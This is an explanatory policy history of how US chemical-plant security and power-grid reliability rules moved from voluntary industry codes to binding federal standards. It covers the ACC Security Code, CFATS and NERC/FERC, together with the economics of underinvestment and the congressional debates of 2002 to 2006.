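# How Security Rules for US Chemical Plants and the Power Grid Went from Voluntary to Mandatory

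## Chemical plants, the power grid and the kinds of rule that can protect them

Private companies own most of the chemical plants and much of the electric power grid in the United States, and a failure at either can hurt people who have nothing to do with those companies. Both industries at first followed rules they wrote themselves. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American Chemistry Council (ACC), the main trade association of large chemical makers, adopted a security code that bound only its members. In 2006 Congress authorised federal rules, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which lapsed in 2023. From the 1960s, electricity companies followed voluntary reliability rules. In 2005, two years after a blackout that hit about 50 million people in the US and Canada, Congress passed a law to make such rules binding, and they now also cover cybersecurity.

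"Voluntary" here means that no law enforces the rule, though a trade association may still require its members to follow it. A mandatory rule is enforced by law, with inspections and penalties.

### How an attacker can use a chemical site

An attacker can release a plant's chemicals on site, for instance by blowing up a tank, or steal them for use elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* (2006) draws this distinction and rates the near-term risk of death and injury as relatively low because terrorists had attempted few attacks on American chemical sites.

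The Department of Homeland Security's *Appendix to Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) divides the dangers more finely. A release can be a toxic cloud, a vapour cloud that explodes, or the detonation of an explosive. Theft or "diversion" (obtaining the goods by deception, such as a false order) matters for chemicals that can serve as weapons or as ingredients for weapons and bombs. The appendix also has a sabotage category, for chemicals that become dangerous when mixed with common materials. One substance can fall into several categories. According to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran CFATS in its later years, a site had to report chlorine as a release danger at 2,500 pounds but as a theft danger at 500.

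Toxic releases reach much further than fires and explosions. Farmer (2004), in *Homeland Security and the Private Sector*, a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, compared the worst-case scenarios that plants had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In the median scenario for a toxic chemical, serious injury was possible up to 1.6 miles away, and about 1,500 people lived within range. For flammable chemicals, the medians were 0.4 miles and 15 people. Some sites were far above the median, since chlorine from a 90-ton rail tank car could spread as far as 14 miles in a city. The population counts include everyone in a full circle around the plant, so they overstate the toll of a single release, which the wind carries in one direction.

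Stolen chemicals can cause harm at any distance from the plant. The men who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 made their explosive from ammonium nitrate, an ordinary fertiliser.

### How a fault spreads across the grid

Generators produce electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it across regions, and low-voltage distribution lines deliver it to homes and businesses. The generators and high-voltage lines form the bulk power system, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates at the federal level. North America has four large networks, or interconnections, and FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024) compares each to one large machine.

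A failure on one power line can spread through the grid for physical reasons, in what engineers call a cascading failure. Companies can store little electricity cheaply, so generators must produce it as customers use it. Current flows along every available path, and operators can't steer it with a valve. When a line drops out, its power shifts at once to other lines, including those that belong to other companies. Protective relays, which disconnect a line when they detect a fault or too much current, may then disconnect an overloaded neighbouring line too. This protects that line from damage but puts still more current on the rest.

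On 2 July 1996 a power line in Idaho sagged into a tree and shut down. A relay on a parallel line wrongly reacted to the same fault and shut that line down. According to FERC, the disturbances that day and the next affected two million people in 14 US states, two Canadian provinces and part of Mexico.

The industry's main defence is the N-1 criterion ("N minus one"). Operators must run the system so that it would survive the sudden loss of its most important single generator or line. After such a loss, they have at most 30 minutes to return the system to normal limits, and they must then prepare it for the next loss. An operator who neglects this puts other companies' customers at risk along with its own.

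### Why a company may buy too little protection

An externality is a cost or benefit that a decision imposes on people who have no part in making it. A plant owner deciding whether to hire guards will count the buildings, stock and sales that would be lost in an attack, but will count the neighbours' injuries only as far as a court or regulator requires. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed nearly 4,000 people outright by some estimates. Farmer recounts that India's courts ordered the plant's owner, Union Carbide, to pay $470 million to more than 566,000 survivors and dependants, or about $830 each.

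Bankruptcy law widens the gap, as the economist Peter Orszag told the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks (Orszag (2003), in *Statement of Peter R. Orszag to the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks*). Once an attack is bad enough to wipe out a firm, its owners lose nothing more if the attack is ten times worse, so they have no financial reason to pay to prevent the extra damage. The gap is clearest with theft, because chemicals stolen from a badly guarded store can kill people in another city without damaging the store.

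Companies can also endanger one another. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) modelled airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. An airline with perfect scanners can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from a careless airline, which is how the bomb reached Pan Am flight 103 in 1988. Each airline therefore gets less protection for its money when the others don't screen. Companies on the power grid depend on one another's security in a similar way.

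In an example with invented numbers, companies A and B share a grid. Over ten years, each has a 20 per cent chance of a serious fault on its own lines, independently of the other, and any such fault blacks out both. A blackout costs each company $100 million, and a second one adds nothing to the loss. Protection removes the risk of a fault on the buyer's own lines but not on the other company's. If neither buys it, the chance of at least one fault is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8), or 36 per cent, so each company's expected loss is $36 million.

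| Expected cost over ten years (invented, $ million) | Protection costs 18 | Protection costs 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies protect | 18 each | 22 each |
| Only A protects | A 38, B 20 | A 42, B 20 |
| Neither protects | 36 each | 36 each |

If protection costs $18 million, A should protect when B does, because it would otherwise expect to lose $20 million. If B does not protect, A would pay $18 million and still expect to lose $20 million because of B's lines. That totals $38 million, against $36 million for doing nothing. Each company therefore does best by copying the other, and they can get stuck doing nothing, at twice what each would pay if both protected. Kunreuther and Heal proved a similar result for any number of identical firms. Over a certain range of costs, either all of them invest or none does.

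When protection costs $22 million, the problem becomes one of free riders, firms that benefit from others' precautions without paying for their own. B saves money by doing nothing whether or not A protects. If A does protect, for example, doing nothing costs B $20 million instead of $22 million. The same holds for A, so neither firm protects and each loses $36 million, when each could have paid $22 million if both had protected.

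An enforceable agreement between A and B would solve both of these problems, but it would not deal with harm to outsiders. Suppose a blackout also costs customers $300 million that the companies never have to repay, and that protection costs $60 million per company. Together the companies would spend $120 million to save themselves $72 million, so they would agree to do nothing. But protection would spare the customers an expected loss of $108 million, for a total benefit of $180 million. Only the customers, or a government acting for them, have a reason to insist on protection.

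The argument does not fit the two sectors equally well. Farmer judged the gap between private and public benefit to be probably as large for chemicals as for any critical industry. In electricity, regulators already let utilities recover the cost of reliability through customers' bills, but local regulators might refuse to raise bills for equipment that mainly protected the wider region. Interdependence, however, is mainly a grid problem. A security failure at one chemical plant does not make other plants easier to attack, though a plant with poor security may still benefit from public trust that more careful plants have spent money to earn.

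Government intervention is not guaranteed to do better. Orszag favoured it but warned that governments in practice have poor information and face political pressure. He thought this danger was greatest in fast-changing markets.

### From guidance to law

Guidance is the weakest kind of rule. An industry body or an agency publishes good practice, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. In June 2002, the industry-founded body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability rules, issued security guidelines of this kind.

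A code that a trade association requires its members to follow, such as the ACC's Security Code, has more force because the association can threaten to expel those who disregard it. But such a code does not bind companies outside the association. Heal, Kunreuther and Orszag argued in the policy brief *Interdependent Security* (2002) that an airline association's baggage rules would achieve little unless members also refused bags from airlines that did not follow them. Chemical makers had no similar way to put pressure on many of the sites that mattered. CISA's *How It All Began* (2022) lists semiconductor makers, breweries and water parks among the holders of dangerous chemicals, and few of those would join a chemical trade association.

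Companies can go further and sign a contract in which they agree to follow the rules and pay a set fine for each breach. The other party can sue for the money. This requires no new law, but a company can still decline to sign.

A legal standard with inspection takes that choice away. Under CFATS, the Department of Homeland Security could inspect high-risk sites, fine them and order them to cease operations. On the grid, penalties can exceed $1 million per day for each violation, though FERC says the highest penalties are typically for egregious cases, such as violations that lead to cascading blackouts.

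Such a standard can come from audited self-regulation, in which an industry body writes and enforces the rules, and a public agency approves them and can step in. For the grid, NERC drafts the standards and puts them to a vote of industry groups, and FERC then approves or rejects them. FERC can order NERC to address a problem but cannot write the standard itself.

How binding a rule is and how much choice it leaves the company are separate questions. A prescriptive rule specifies the measures a company must take, such as building a fence of a given height, while a performance standard specifies the result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. Orszag gave the example of an indoor arena. Regulators could specify the devices in its ventilation system, or they could require that the system contain a given biological attack within a set time. Orszag preferred the second approach because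 it gives firms a reason to look for cheaper methods. However, compliance with a performance standard is harder to check. An inspector can measure a fence but has to use judgement to decide whether a site could delay intruders until the police arrive.

In Section 550, the clause that authorised CFATS, Congress told the department to set performance standards based on risk. The N-1 criterion is also a performance rule, since it specifies what the grid must survive and lets operators decide how. Performance rules are harder to apply to cybersecurity. Grid operation mostly involves quantities that engineers can measure, as FERC staff observe, while cyber defence depends much more on subjective choices among technical options.

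### Accidents and attackers

Safety rules at chemical plants and reliability rules on the grid deal mainly with accidents, worn equipment and bad weather, while security rules deal with people who mean to do harm and can study the defences first. The Congressional Research Service (2004) pointed out that two environmental laws already required chemical sites to plan for accidental releases, but neither addressed terrorism.

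Planning for an attack requires different assumptions from planning for an accident. The EPA's worst case was the rupture of the single largest vessel or pipe on a site. Farmer reports that when the Department of Homeland Security drew up attack scenarios, it treated every chemical on the site as at risk. An attacker might also wait for the worst wind, or strike where emergency crews cannot get through. The safety laws made hazards public so that residents would take an interest in emergency planning, but the same information could help an attacker pick a target.

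The grid's N-1 criterion guards against the loss of one component at a time, but a saboteur could attack several high-voltage transformers at once. Each weighs around 400,000 pounds, utilities keep few spares, and a replacement can take months.

Only a few of the grid's reliability standards deal with security. In August 2023 FERC counted more than 80 mandatory standards, of which 13 dealt with cybersecurity and one with physical security. The others cover matters such as operator training, back-up plans and keeping trees away from lines. Much of the grid's history is therefore evidence of how an industry came under binding rules to prevent accidents, and only the later part concerns attacks.

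### Who enforces the rules, and when they came

The Department of Homeland Security, which opened in March 2003 and includes CISA, wrote and enforced the chemical rules. The EPA handles chemical accidents. On the grid, six regional bodies do most of the checking for NERC, under FERC's oversight, while state commissions supervise local distribution lines.

Binding federal rules for chemical plants and the power grid took effect in June 2007, but only the grid's rules are still in force. Congress let the authority for the chemical rules, known as CFATS, expire on 28 July 2023, and CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Appendix A Chemicals of Interest (COI) List* carries a notice that the agency cannot enforce them. Most of the later dates below for chemical plants come from CISA and the Department of Homeland Security, and most of those for the grid come from FERC.

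| Date | Chemical plants | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| November 1965 | | Blackout hits 30 million people in the US Northeast and Ontario |
| 1968 | | Utilities form NERC, which relies on voluntary rules |
| 1986 and 1990 | Congress passes laws on planning for chemical accidents | |
| 2002 | ACC adopts its Security Code | NERC issues security guidelines |
| 2003 | | Blackout of 14 August; NERC adopts a temporary cybersecurity standard without legal force |
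| 2005 | | Congress adds Section 215 to the Federal Power Act, the basis for binding standards |
| July 2006 | | FERC certifies NERC as the body that writes and enforces them |
| October 2006 | Section 550 becomes law | |
| April 2007 | Department of Homeland Security publishes the CFATS rule | |
| June 2007 | CFATS takes effect, except for its list of chemicals | First 83 binding standards take effect |
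| November 2007 | Final list of more than 300 chemicals takes effect | |
| July 2023 | CFATS expires | |

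## The chemical industry's own security code after 11 September 2001

The ACC added its Security Code to an older programme, Responsible Care, which set environmental, health and safety rules for members. The code adopted much of that programme's approach, including letting companies set their own targets.

### Responsible Care

The ACC, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care in 1989. The Bhopal gas leak five years earlier had damaged the whole industry's reputation. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls also showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. A careful company therefore had reason to worry about how careless ones behaved.

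The programme had six codes containing more than 100 practices, in areas such as pollution, worker safety and transport. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste but gave no figure, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year companies assessed their own progress and sent the results, signed by the chief executive, to the association.

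At first the association put little pressure on companies that fell behind. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, it set no deadline, and only a consultant who tabulated the results knew how each company was doing. In 1996 the board set a deadline of December 1999 and began naming the laggards to one of its committees, whose members urged those companies to do more. One board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

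From 1994, members could also invite an outside team to review their management systems, and about half had done so by July 2000. The team checked, for example, that a company had a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan would work.

### From guidelines to a code

The ACC was working on security guidelines before the attacks of 11 September, as Martin Durbin, its managing director for security, told a Senate committee in 2005. The ACC published them in October 2001 with two smaller trade associations. The guidelines were voluntary and suggested measures that plant managers could adapt to their own sites.

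In January 2002 the board began work on a compulsory code. By 8 February the trade magazine ISHN had reported in *Chemical companies to boost security* (2002) that members would have to screen their sites, assess weaknesses, make improvements and have outsiders verify them. The board adopted the code on 5 June 2002. Some later accounts date it to 2001, the year of the guidelines.

The American Chemistry Council's *Implementation Guide for Responsible Care Security Code of Management Practices* (July 2002) details the code's thirteen practices, which include commitment from senior managers, cybersecurity, staff training, plans for responding to threats, and internal audits. Members had until 30 June 2005 to put all thirteen in place, but the council set earlier deadlines for securing individual sites.

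### How companies ranked their sites

Companies first sorted their sites into four tiers, with the most urgent in Tier 1. For each dangerous process on a site, they imagined the worst attack and scored it from 1 to 4 on three scales. The ACC called the first scale "difficulty", although a high score meant an attack would be easy.

| Score | Difficulty of attack | Severity: people within range | Attractiveness as a target |
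|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs a trained, coordinated group that can get past several layers of security | Toxic: up to 1,000; flammable: up to 100 | Limited local attention |
| 2 | Small group that must enter a restricted area, or an insider | Toxic: 1,000 to 10,000; flammable: 100 to 1,000 | Could disrupt the local economy or force evacuations |
| 3 | Small group that need not enter a restricted area | Toxic: 10,000 to 100,000; flammable: 1,000 to 10,000 | Could affect the regional economy |
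| 4 | One person with readily available equipment | Toxic: 100,000 or more; flammable: 10,000 or more | Next to a major landmark, or could affect the national economy |

The three scores add up to a total between 3 and 12. The ACC worked through an imaginary site with four processes:

| Process | Difficulty | Severity | Attractiveness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank of flammable chemical A, in an unsecured area | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
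| Sphere of toxic chemical B, in a highly secured area | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Tank of highly toxic chemical C | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Highly toxic chemical D, which an attacker could release by adding water | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

Each site took the score of its worst process. In one example, that score was 11 because one person with a water hose might be able to cause the release, so the site went into Tier 1. *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, a case study by von Knebel, places a site with a total of 9 in Tier 2.

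Because the scores are added together, chemicals A and B both score 7, even though an attack on B could endanger at least 100,000 people and an attack on A no more than 1,000. B's much better security offsets the difference. Each extra point for severity represents roughly ten times as many people, but it adds no more to the total than one step on another scale. This did limited harm because the ranking mainly determined how soon a company had to act, not how well it had to protect the site.

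Only sites with processes under the stricter levels of the EPA's accident rules went through this scoring. The rest started in Tier 4, and companies had until September 2002 to decide, using their own engineering judgement, whether any of these sites belonged in a higher tier. A site might move up, for example, because it held chemicals that terrorists could use in weapons or because attackers could hit several neighbouring tanks at once.

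### Assessing and improving a site

Companies then examined each site for weaknesses. They could use a method from Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, one from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an engineering body, or their own if the Center judged it equivalent. Under each method, a team looked at what an attacker might want on the site, how the attack might happen and which layers of protection were in place against it. The ACC also told companies to look at neighbouring sites, since an intruder might come in through a badly kept fence at the plant next door. Tier 4 sites needed only a reduced version of the assessment.

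The company then chose its improvements, which had to be "commensurate with risks". It also had to consider inherently safer approaches, which means changing a process or chemical to reduce the harm it could cause. But the ACC did not prescribe particular measures or set a performance standard. It described the sample measures in its guide as ideas that companies were free to ignore.

What the ACC did fix was the timetable:

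| Tier | Finish assessment by | Make improvements by | Have them verified by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 December 2002 | 31 December 2003 | 31 March 2004 |
| 2 | 30 June 2003 | 30 June 2004 | 30 September 2004 |
| 3 | 31 December 2003 | 31 December 2004 | 31 March 2005 |
| 4 | 31 December 2003 | 31 December 2004 | Not required |

The guide gives 31 March 2003 as the verification date for Tier 1, nine months before the improvements were due. This looks like a misprint for 2004, because elsewhere the ACC allowed three months between the two deadlines.

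### What the outside verifiers checked

No earlier Responsible Care code had made outside verification compulsory. The ACC suggested firefighters, police officers, state emergency planners, insurance auditors and security consultants as verifiers. Each company chose its own, though the ACC urged caution about using anyone the company already paid for other services.

The verifier only had to confirm that the company had installed the physical improvements it had chosen, such as cameras and gates. The verifier did not have to judge whether the assessment was sound or whether the improvements were enough. A plant that had overlooked an unguarded entrance could therefore pass if it had installed the cameras it had promised.

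The check also left out cybersecurity and changes to chemical processes. It happened only once, and the verifier did not have to sign anything, since the company kept its own record of the result. The ACC argued that process changes were hard for outsiders to evaluate and could reveal business secrets. The simpler check also meant a local fire officer could do it.

Companies reported their progress to the ACC, but the ACC did not check the reports, according to *Homeland Security* (2003) by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, then called the General Accounting Office. GAO concluded that the ACC had no mechanism to make members comply with Responsible Care, even though compliance was a condition of membership. ACC officials told GAO that as of April 2002 they had not expelled any company for failing to comply. The board adopted the Security Code two months later, so this record concerns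 the wider programme. Nash notes that some companies reportedly resigned when the ACC pressed them to do better. Antitrust law may also have made the ACC cautious, since it often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

A trade association could expel members, however. The National Association of Chemical Distributors, which represents companies that store and deliver chemicals, expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to take part in a review of their policies. It later expelled nine more for refusing on-site inspections. Distributors had a commercial reason to accept these reviews and inspections, because Responsible Care required chemical makers to check their distributors' practices, and a maker that disliked what it found could switch distributors.

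### Whom the code left out

In 2005 the ACC had 128 members, which made about 90 per cent of the country's basic industrial chemicals, according to Durbin. Yet GAO found that members owned or operated only about 1,000, or 7 per cent, of the 15,000 sites that had to file accident plans with the EPA because of the toxic or flammable chemicals they held.

The figures differ so much because most of these sites are outside the chemical industry. Agriculture, including fertiliser production and farm supply, accounted for 31 per cent of the hazardous processes at the 15,000 sites. Water and sewage works accounted for 18 per cent, the same share as chemical manufacturing. An EPA official told GAO that the largest quantities of the most dangerous chemicals were at sites that used chemicals rather than made them.

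The 7 per cent figure overstates the gap in some ways, because it gives a small farm supplier the same weight as one of the 123 sites where a worst-case toxic release could threaten an area with more than a million residents. Some non-members also had rules to follow. The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represents many smaller companies, required its members to adopt the code, and a 2002 law made about 2,000 of the water systems on the EPA's list assess their vulnerability to attack. Other trade associations only issued advice. In 2005 a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security estimated that about 20 per cent of high-risk sites had not taken steps comparable to those of ACC members. Durbin cited this estimate when he asked Congress for a federal law that would cover everyone.

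### How much security improved

GAO's main finding in 2003 was that nobody knew how well prepared the country's chemical sites were. No federal agency tracked what companies had done, and GAO could observe little of it directly. It picked 27 high-risk sites from EPA records and gave the list to the ACC, which found eight willing to host a visit. GAO staff visited six of these and one other site they had contacted independently.

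Inspectors saw new fences, cameras and guards at the ACC members' sites, and work on the code was on schedule. Companies had started making improvements without waiting to finish their assessments. This is good evidence that some members took the code seriously, but sites volunteered for inspection are likely to be better run than others. GAO visited ten more chemical sites for a report in 2005, and representatives of all ten said they had made significant progress in meeting the code's requirements.

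There is little to compare these visits with. The Department of Justice looked at 11 chemical plants, mostly before September 2001, and found their security similar to that of other industrial sites. In 1999 a federal health agency rated security at chemical plants in two communities as fair to very poor. Its staff found barge terminals that anyone could enter and rail cars of chemicals parked near homes.

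The ACC defended the code by pointing to how quickly its members had acted and how much they had spent. Its president, Jack Gerard, said in a statement carried by Security Magazine that members "didn't wait for an act of Congress". Durbin testified that by July 2005 members had assessed all 2,040 of their sites, outsiders had verified the improvements at virtually all of those that needed it, and companies had spent more than $2 billion on security since the attacks. That is roughly $1 million per site, although some of the money went on protecting chemicals in transit. He also noted that the Coast Guard, which enforces security rules at ports, had accepted the code as an alternative way for chemical plants there to comply. The Coast Guard's acceptance is stronger support for the code than the spending figures, because the Coast Guard had legal duties of its own and had inspected the plants.

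By 2018 the ACC's total for companies' security spending had reached $17 billion. The American Chemistry Council's fact sheet *Security Code* (2024) puts it at more than $27 billion since 2001, including over $2 billion in 2023. These totals don't show how much safer the companies' sites became, and after 2007 some of the money presumably went on measures that federal rules required anyway.

### Whether Responsible Care changed its members

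Economists have better data on pollution, because American factories must report their toxic releases every year. King and Lenox used these reports to test whether Responsible Care worked. They followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

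King and Lenox considered two competing predictions. Members might improve faster than other companies because they could learn from one another and would be embarrassed to fall behind. Or some might join for the reputation and then do little, since nobody would punish them. They found no evidence that members improved faster. In one statistical model, members improved more slowly. In another, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, membership made no statistically significant difference.

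A weakness of the comparison is that companies that joined tended to have dirtier plants than their competitors. If they joined because they were struggling to cut pollution and wanted help, their slow progress might have had nothing to do with the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger made this criticism in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* and tried to correct for the problem, using data on 2,735 plants and 1,523 companies from 1988 to 2001.

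Their method relied on companies joining as a whole. If local politicians pressed Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow might become more likely to join Responsible Care, but the pressure would not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used such facts about a company's other plants to predict membership, which let them separate the effect of the programme from the reasons a particular plant was clean or dirty. The method would give misleading results if a cleaner process at one plant made it much cheaper to clean up the others, and they ran statistical tests for this.

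In a working-paper version of the study, membership did not reduce pollution on average. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants had 7 to 9 per cent more air pollution than similar non-member plants, weighted by toxicity and adjusted for workforce size. Average pollution across all plants was falling by about 6 per cent a year, so joining offset roughly a year's decline.

The ACC planned to require third-party certification of its members' Responsible Care systems by the end of 2005. But Von Knebel cites a 2019 study that found third-party certification had no statistically discernible effect on plants' emissions.

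Other parts of Responsible Care may have worked better. Nash describes research on 16 medium-sized companies. Some said the programme had barely changed what they did, but all 16 had set up safety checks on the companies that transported their chemicals. The pollution studies could not have detected these checks.

None of the statistical studies described here measures security, so they cannot show whether the Security Code made plants harder to attack. There are reasons to expect that it did better than the earlier programme. It set firm deadlines from the start and required an outside check, and an attack would destroy a company's own property. But outsiders can see pollution much more easily than a weakness in a plant's defences. If companies could fall behind on pollution without penalty even when the figures were public, they could probably do the same on security.

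### The 2021 revision

The board of the American Chemistry Council (ACC) updated the code in 2021, long after federal rules took effect. The ACC says the new version puts more emphasis on cybersecurity and its links to physical security. It has ten practices instead of thirteen and is still compulsory for ACC members and for the transport and other companies that join Responsible Care as partners.

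Companies must now verify that their security systems are effective, whereas in 2002 they only had to show that they had installed what they had promised. They can do this through testing, audits, third-party review "or other means", so outside review of a site's security is optional. Auditors still certify each company's Responsible Care system as a whole, and the certification firm BSI notes in *Chemical Responsible Care* that companies must renew this certification every three years.

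## The fight in Congress over chemical plant security, 2002 to 2006

Congress took five years after September 2001 to pass a chemical security law. By 2005 the Bush administration and the ACC both said they wanted one, and the remaining arguments were mostly about what it should contain.

### Corzine's bill

Senator Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a chemical security bill in 1999. Senator Jon Corzine, also a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the first such bill after the September 11 attacks, the *Chemical Security Act of 2001*, on 31 October 2001. The Senate environment committee approved an amended version by 19 votes to 0 on 25 July 2002.

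The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works explained the amended bill in its report, *Chemical Security Act of 2002* (2002). The EPA would choose high-priority sites from the 15,000 that already filed accident plans. Each would have a year from the date of the regulations to assess its weaknesses and 18 months to send the EPA a plan to address them. The plan would have to include safer technology as far as practicable, given cost and engineering.

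The ACC said it did not oppose the bill but wanted to change it, according to EHS Today's *Senate Committee Approves Chemical Safety Bill* (2002). It said it worried that Congress would slow work already under way. The bill would have given companies until March 2005 to submit plans, 15 months after the ACC's own deadline for securing its most urgent sites. James Inhofe, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, feared the bill could "stop industry efforts dead in their tracks".

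This was a reasonable concern, since a company halfway through a security project might pause until it knew what the government would require. The committee had tried to prevent such delays by letting companies submit their plans before the EPA proposed its rules. If the EPA approved a plan, the company would not have to revise it.

After the vote, the ACC and other trade associations, including oil and farm groups, campaigned against the bill. They objected mainly to the provisions on safer technology and to the EPA's role. Several Republicans who had voted for the bill in committee later opposed it, and the full Senate never voted on it.

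### Inhofe's rival bill

Republicans won control of the Senate in November 2002, and Inhofe became chairman of the environment committee. In 2003 Corzine reintroduced his bill and Inhofe offered another. The Congressional Research Service compared the two and found that both would make companies assess their sites and write security plans. The bills differed over which sites to cover, what the plans should contain and how to hold companies and the government to account.

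House members introduced similar versions of both bills in 2005. Under the one like Inhofe's, the Department of Homeland Security would choose the sites, and plans would concentrate on physical security and emergency measures. Under the one like Corzine's, the EPA would choose the sites, and plans would have to include safer technology where practicable. Inhofe's committee approved his bill, but Congress passed neither.

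### The bills of 2005 and 2006

The homeland security committee, under Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, then took the lead in the Senate. She held four hearings in 2005, and on 19 December she and the committee's senior Democrat, Joseph Lieberman, introduced a new bill. The committee's report on the bill, *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Act of 2006* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2006), records the evidence and the votes.

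Under the Collins-Lieberman bill, the Department of Homeland Security would select sites, sort them into tiers by risk and set performance standards for each tier. It would approve or reject every site's plan and normally inspect the riskiest sites once a year. In June 2006 the committee approved the bill 15–0, after votes on amendments had split both parties.

Inhofe then placed a hold on the bill, a notice that he would object to bringing it before the full Senate. According to the Congressional Research Service, he was concerned that it covered drinking water and sewage facilities.

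In the House, Daniel Lungren, a California Republican, introduced a similar bill on 28 June 2006. The homeland security committee sent its version to the full House on 29 September, but the energy and commerce committee had until 17 November to consider it too. Congress was about to break for the November elections, so the bill had no realistic chance of passing before the vote.

### Whether to require safer chemicals and processes

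Inherently safer technology was the most contentious issue. Shortly after the September 2001 attacks, the Blue Plains sewage plant in Washington, DC, adopted it by switching from chlorine to a less volatile bleach.

Lieberman, Lautenberg and their fellow Democrat Daniel Akaka argued that such changes were sometimes better than more guards and gates. Attackers who get past a guard cannot release a chemical that is no longer there. Removing it also makes the site a less attractive target and its neighbours safer from accidents. The senators cited a study by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, which found that almost 300 facilities had already switched to less dangerous chemicals or processes.

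The chemical industry agreed that safer technology could help. GAO visited ten ACC members' sites for its 2005 report, and seven had made process changes as part of their security work. But companies opposed letting government officials overrule their engineers. Durbin told Collins's committee that reducing one danger could increase another. A plant that stores less of a chemical may need more truck deliveries through the neighbourhood. Replacing a toxic chemical may mean running the process at a higher temperature and pressure, which puts workers at risk.

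Durbin also gave historical examples, such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Engineers once regarded CFCs as inherently safer because they reduced the danger of fire, and only later learned that they could damage the ozone layer. Engineers also had no agreed way to measure inherent safety, so a regulator would have no clear test to apply. In 1996 the EPA had decided against making companies analyse safer alternatives, partly because such analysis is most useful when a company is designing a new process.

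Some strong supporters of regulation shared the industry's doubts about requiring safer chemicals. Richard Falkenrath, a former White House homeland security official, testified that chemical companies would never voluntarily provide as much security as society needed, but he advised against letting the government order them to switch to safer chemicals.

Lieberman and Lautenberg proposed a compromise in June 2006. The department would have to place at least 360 sites in its higher-risk tiers. Those sites would have to adopt safer technology unless the company showed that the change would not reduce the risk, would cost too much or was otherwise unfeasible. The committee rejected the amendment 11 to 5. Three Democrats voted against it and one Republican voted for it.

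These exceptions would have met many of Durbin's objections about individual plants. But the department had little experience with chemical processes, and it would still have needed engineers who could tell whether a company's reason for an exception was genuine.

The industry's case was also much stronger for manufacturers than for sites that only use chemicals. GAO's John Stephenson testified that users could generally switch more easily, as Blue Plains had done. A 2006 Senate bill would have required drinking water and sewage plants to replace dangerous gases such as chlorine. Most of the objections about complex manufacturing did not apply to this bill, but Congress did not pass it.

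The House homeland security committee went further than the Senate's. Under its version of Lungren's bill, the department could order a high-risk site to adopt safer technology if this was feasible, would greatly reduce the harm from an attack and would not threaten the company's survival. Companies could appeal to a review board.

### Which agency should regulate

In July 2002 the Bush administration's homeland security strategy made the EPA the lead agency for the chemical industry, so Corzine's choice of the EPA as regulator was not unusual. The agency already administered the accident rules and knew the sites. Lautenberg later asked why the government still trusted the EPA with the security of water systems if the agency's knowledge was irrelevant to security.

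The EPA had considered using its powers over accidents to regulate security as well, but in October 2002 its head, Christine Todd Whitman, announced that it would not. Thomas Dunne, a senior EPA official, later said the attempt would have exposed the agency to long court battles. In December 2003 President Bush gave the Department of Homeland Security the lead role on security, except for water systems.

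One good argument for choosing the department was that it was better placed than the EPA to give companies information about threats. Stephen Flynn, a security expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, testified that without this information, which the government usually controlled, companies could only guess how much to spend on security. Dunne himself told the senators that the department should be in charge, with the EPA in support.

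Industry also suspected that environmental regulators would use security as a pretext. John Chamberlain, a security manager at Shell, said he strongly opposed environmental mandates "pursued under the guise of security". One industry witness opposed rules on safer technology, arguing that the Department of Homeland Security lacked the expertise to regulate chemical processes, but that was also a reason to give the EPA a larger role.

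By 2006 the main bills in both chambers put the department in charge. Lautenberg had accepted this too, and his bill that year required the department only to consult the EPA.

### Whether following the industry's code was enough

ACC members had already spent heavily on their Security Code and did not want to repeat the work for a federal inspector. Durbin said they wanted the department to be able to recognise what they had done, and were not asking for weaker rules than anyone else. The Coast Guard already accepted the code in ports, where about 50 chemical plant operators were using that option in 2005.

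Critics objected that the industry's voluntary programmes were unenforceable and set no measurable goals for reducing hazards. A law that treated membership of such a programme as proof of compliance would have exempted members from anything the programme did not require or enforce, and from anything the Security Code's limited outside checks did not verify.

Under Corzine's bill, the EPA could consider the ACC code's requirements when it wrote the regulations, but it could not exempt a company from the law for following the code. The more accommodating Collins-Lieberman bill let the department accept an industry programme that met every requirement of the law, though the department would still have to approve each site's plan individually.

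George Voinovich, an Ohio Republican, proposed a looser test, under which plans prepared for an industry programme would only need to be "substantially equivalent". His amendment failed on an 8–8 tie. It would also have changed how the bill applied to sites in ports, so the vote does not show how many senators supported the looser test on its own.

This dispute was easier to settle than the one over safer technology, because both sides could accept credit for past work if a regulator checked it. In practice, they had to agree on how closely the regulator would check.

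### Whether states could set stricter rules

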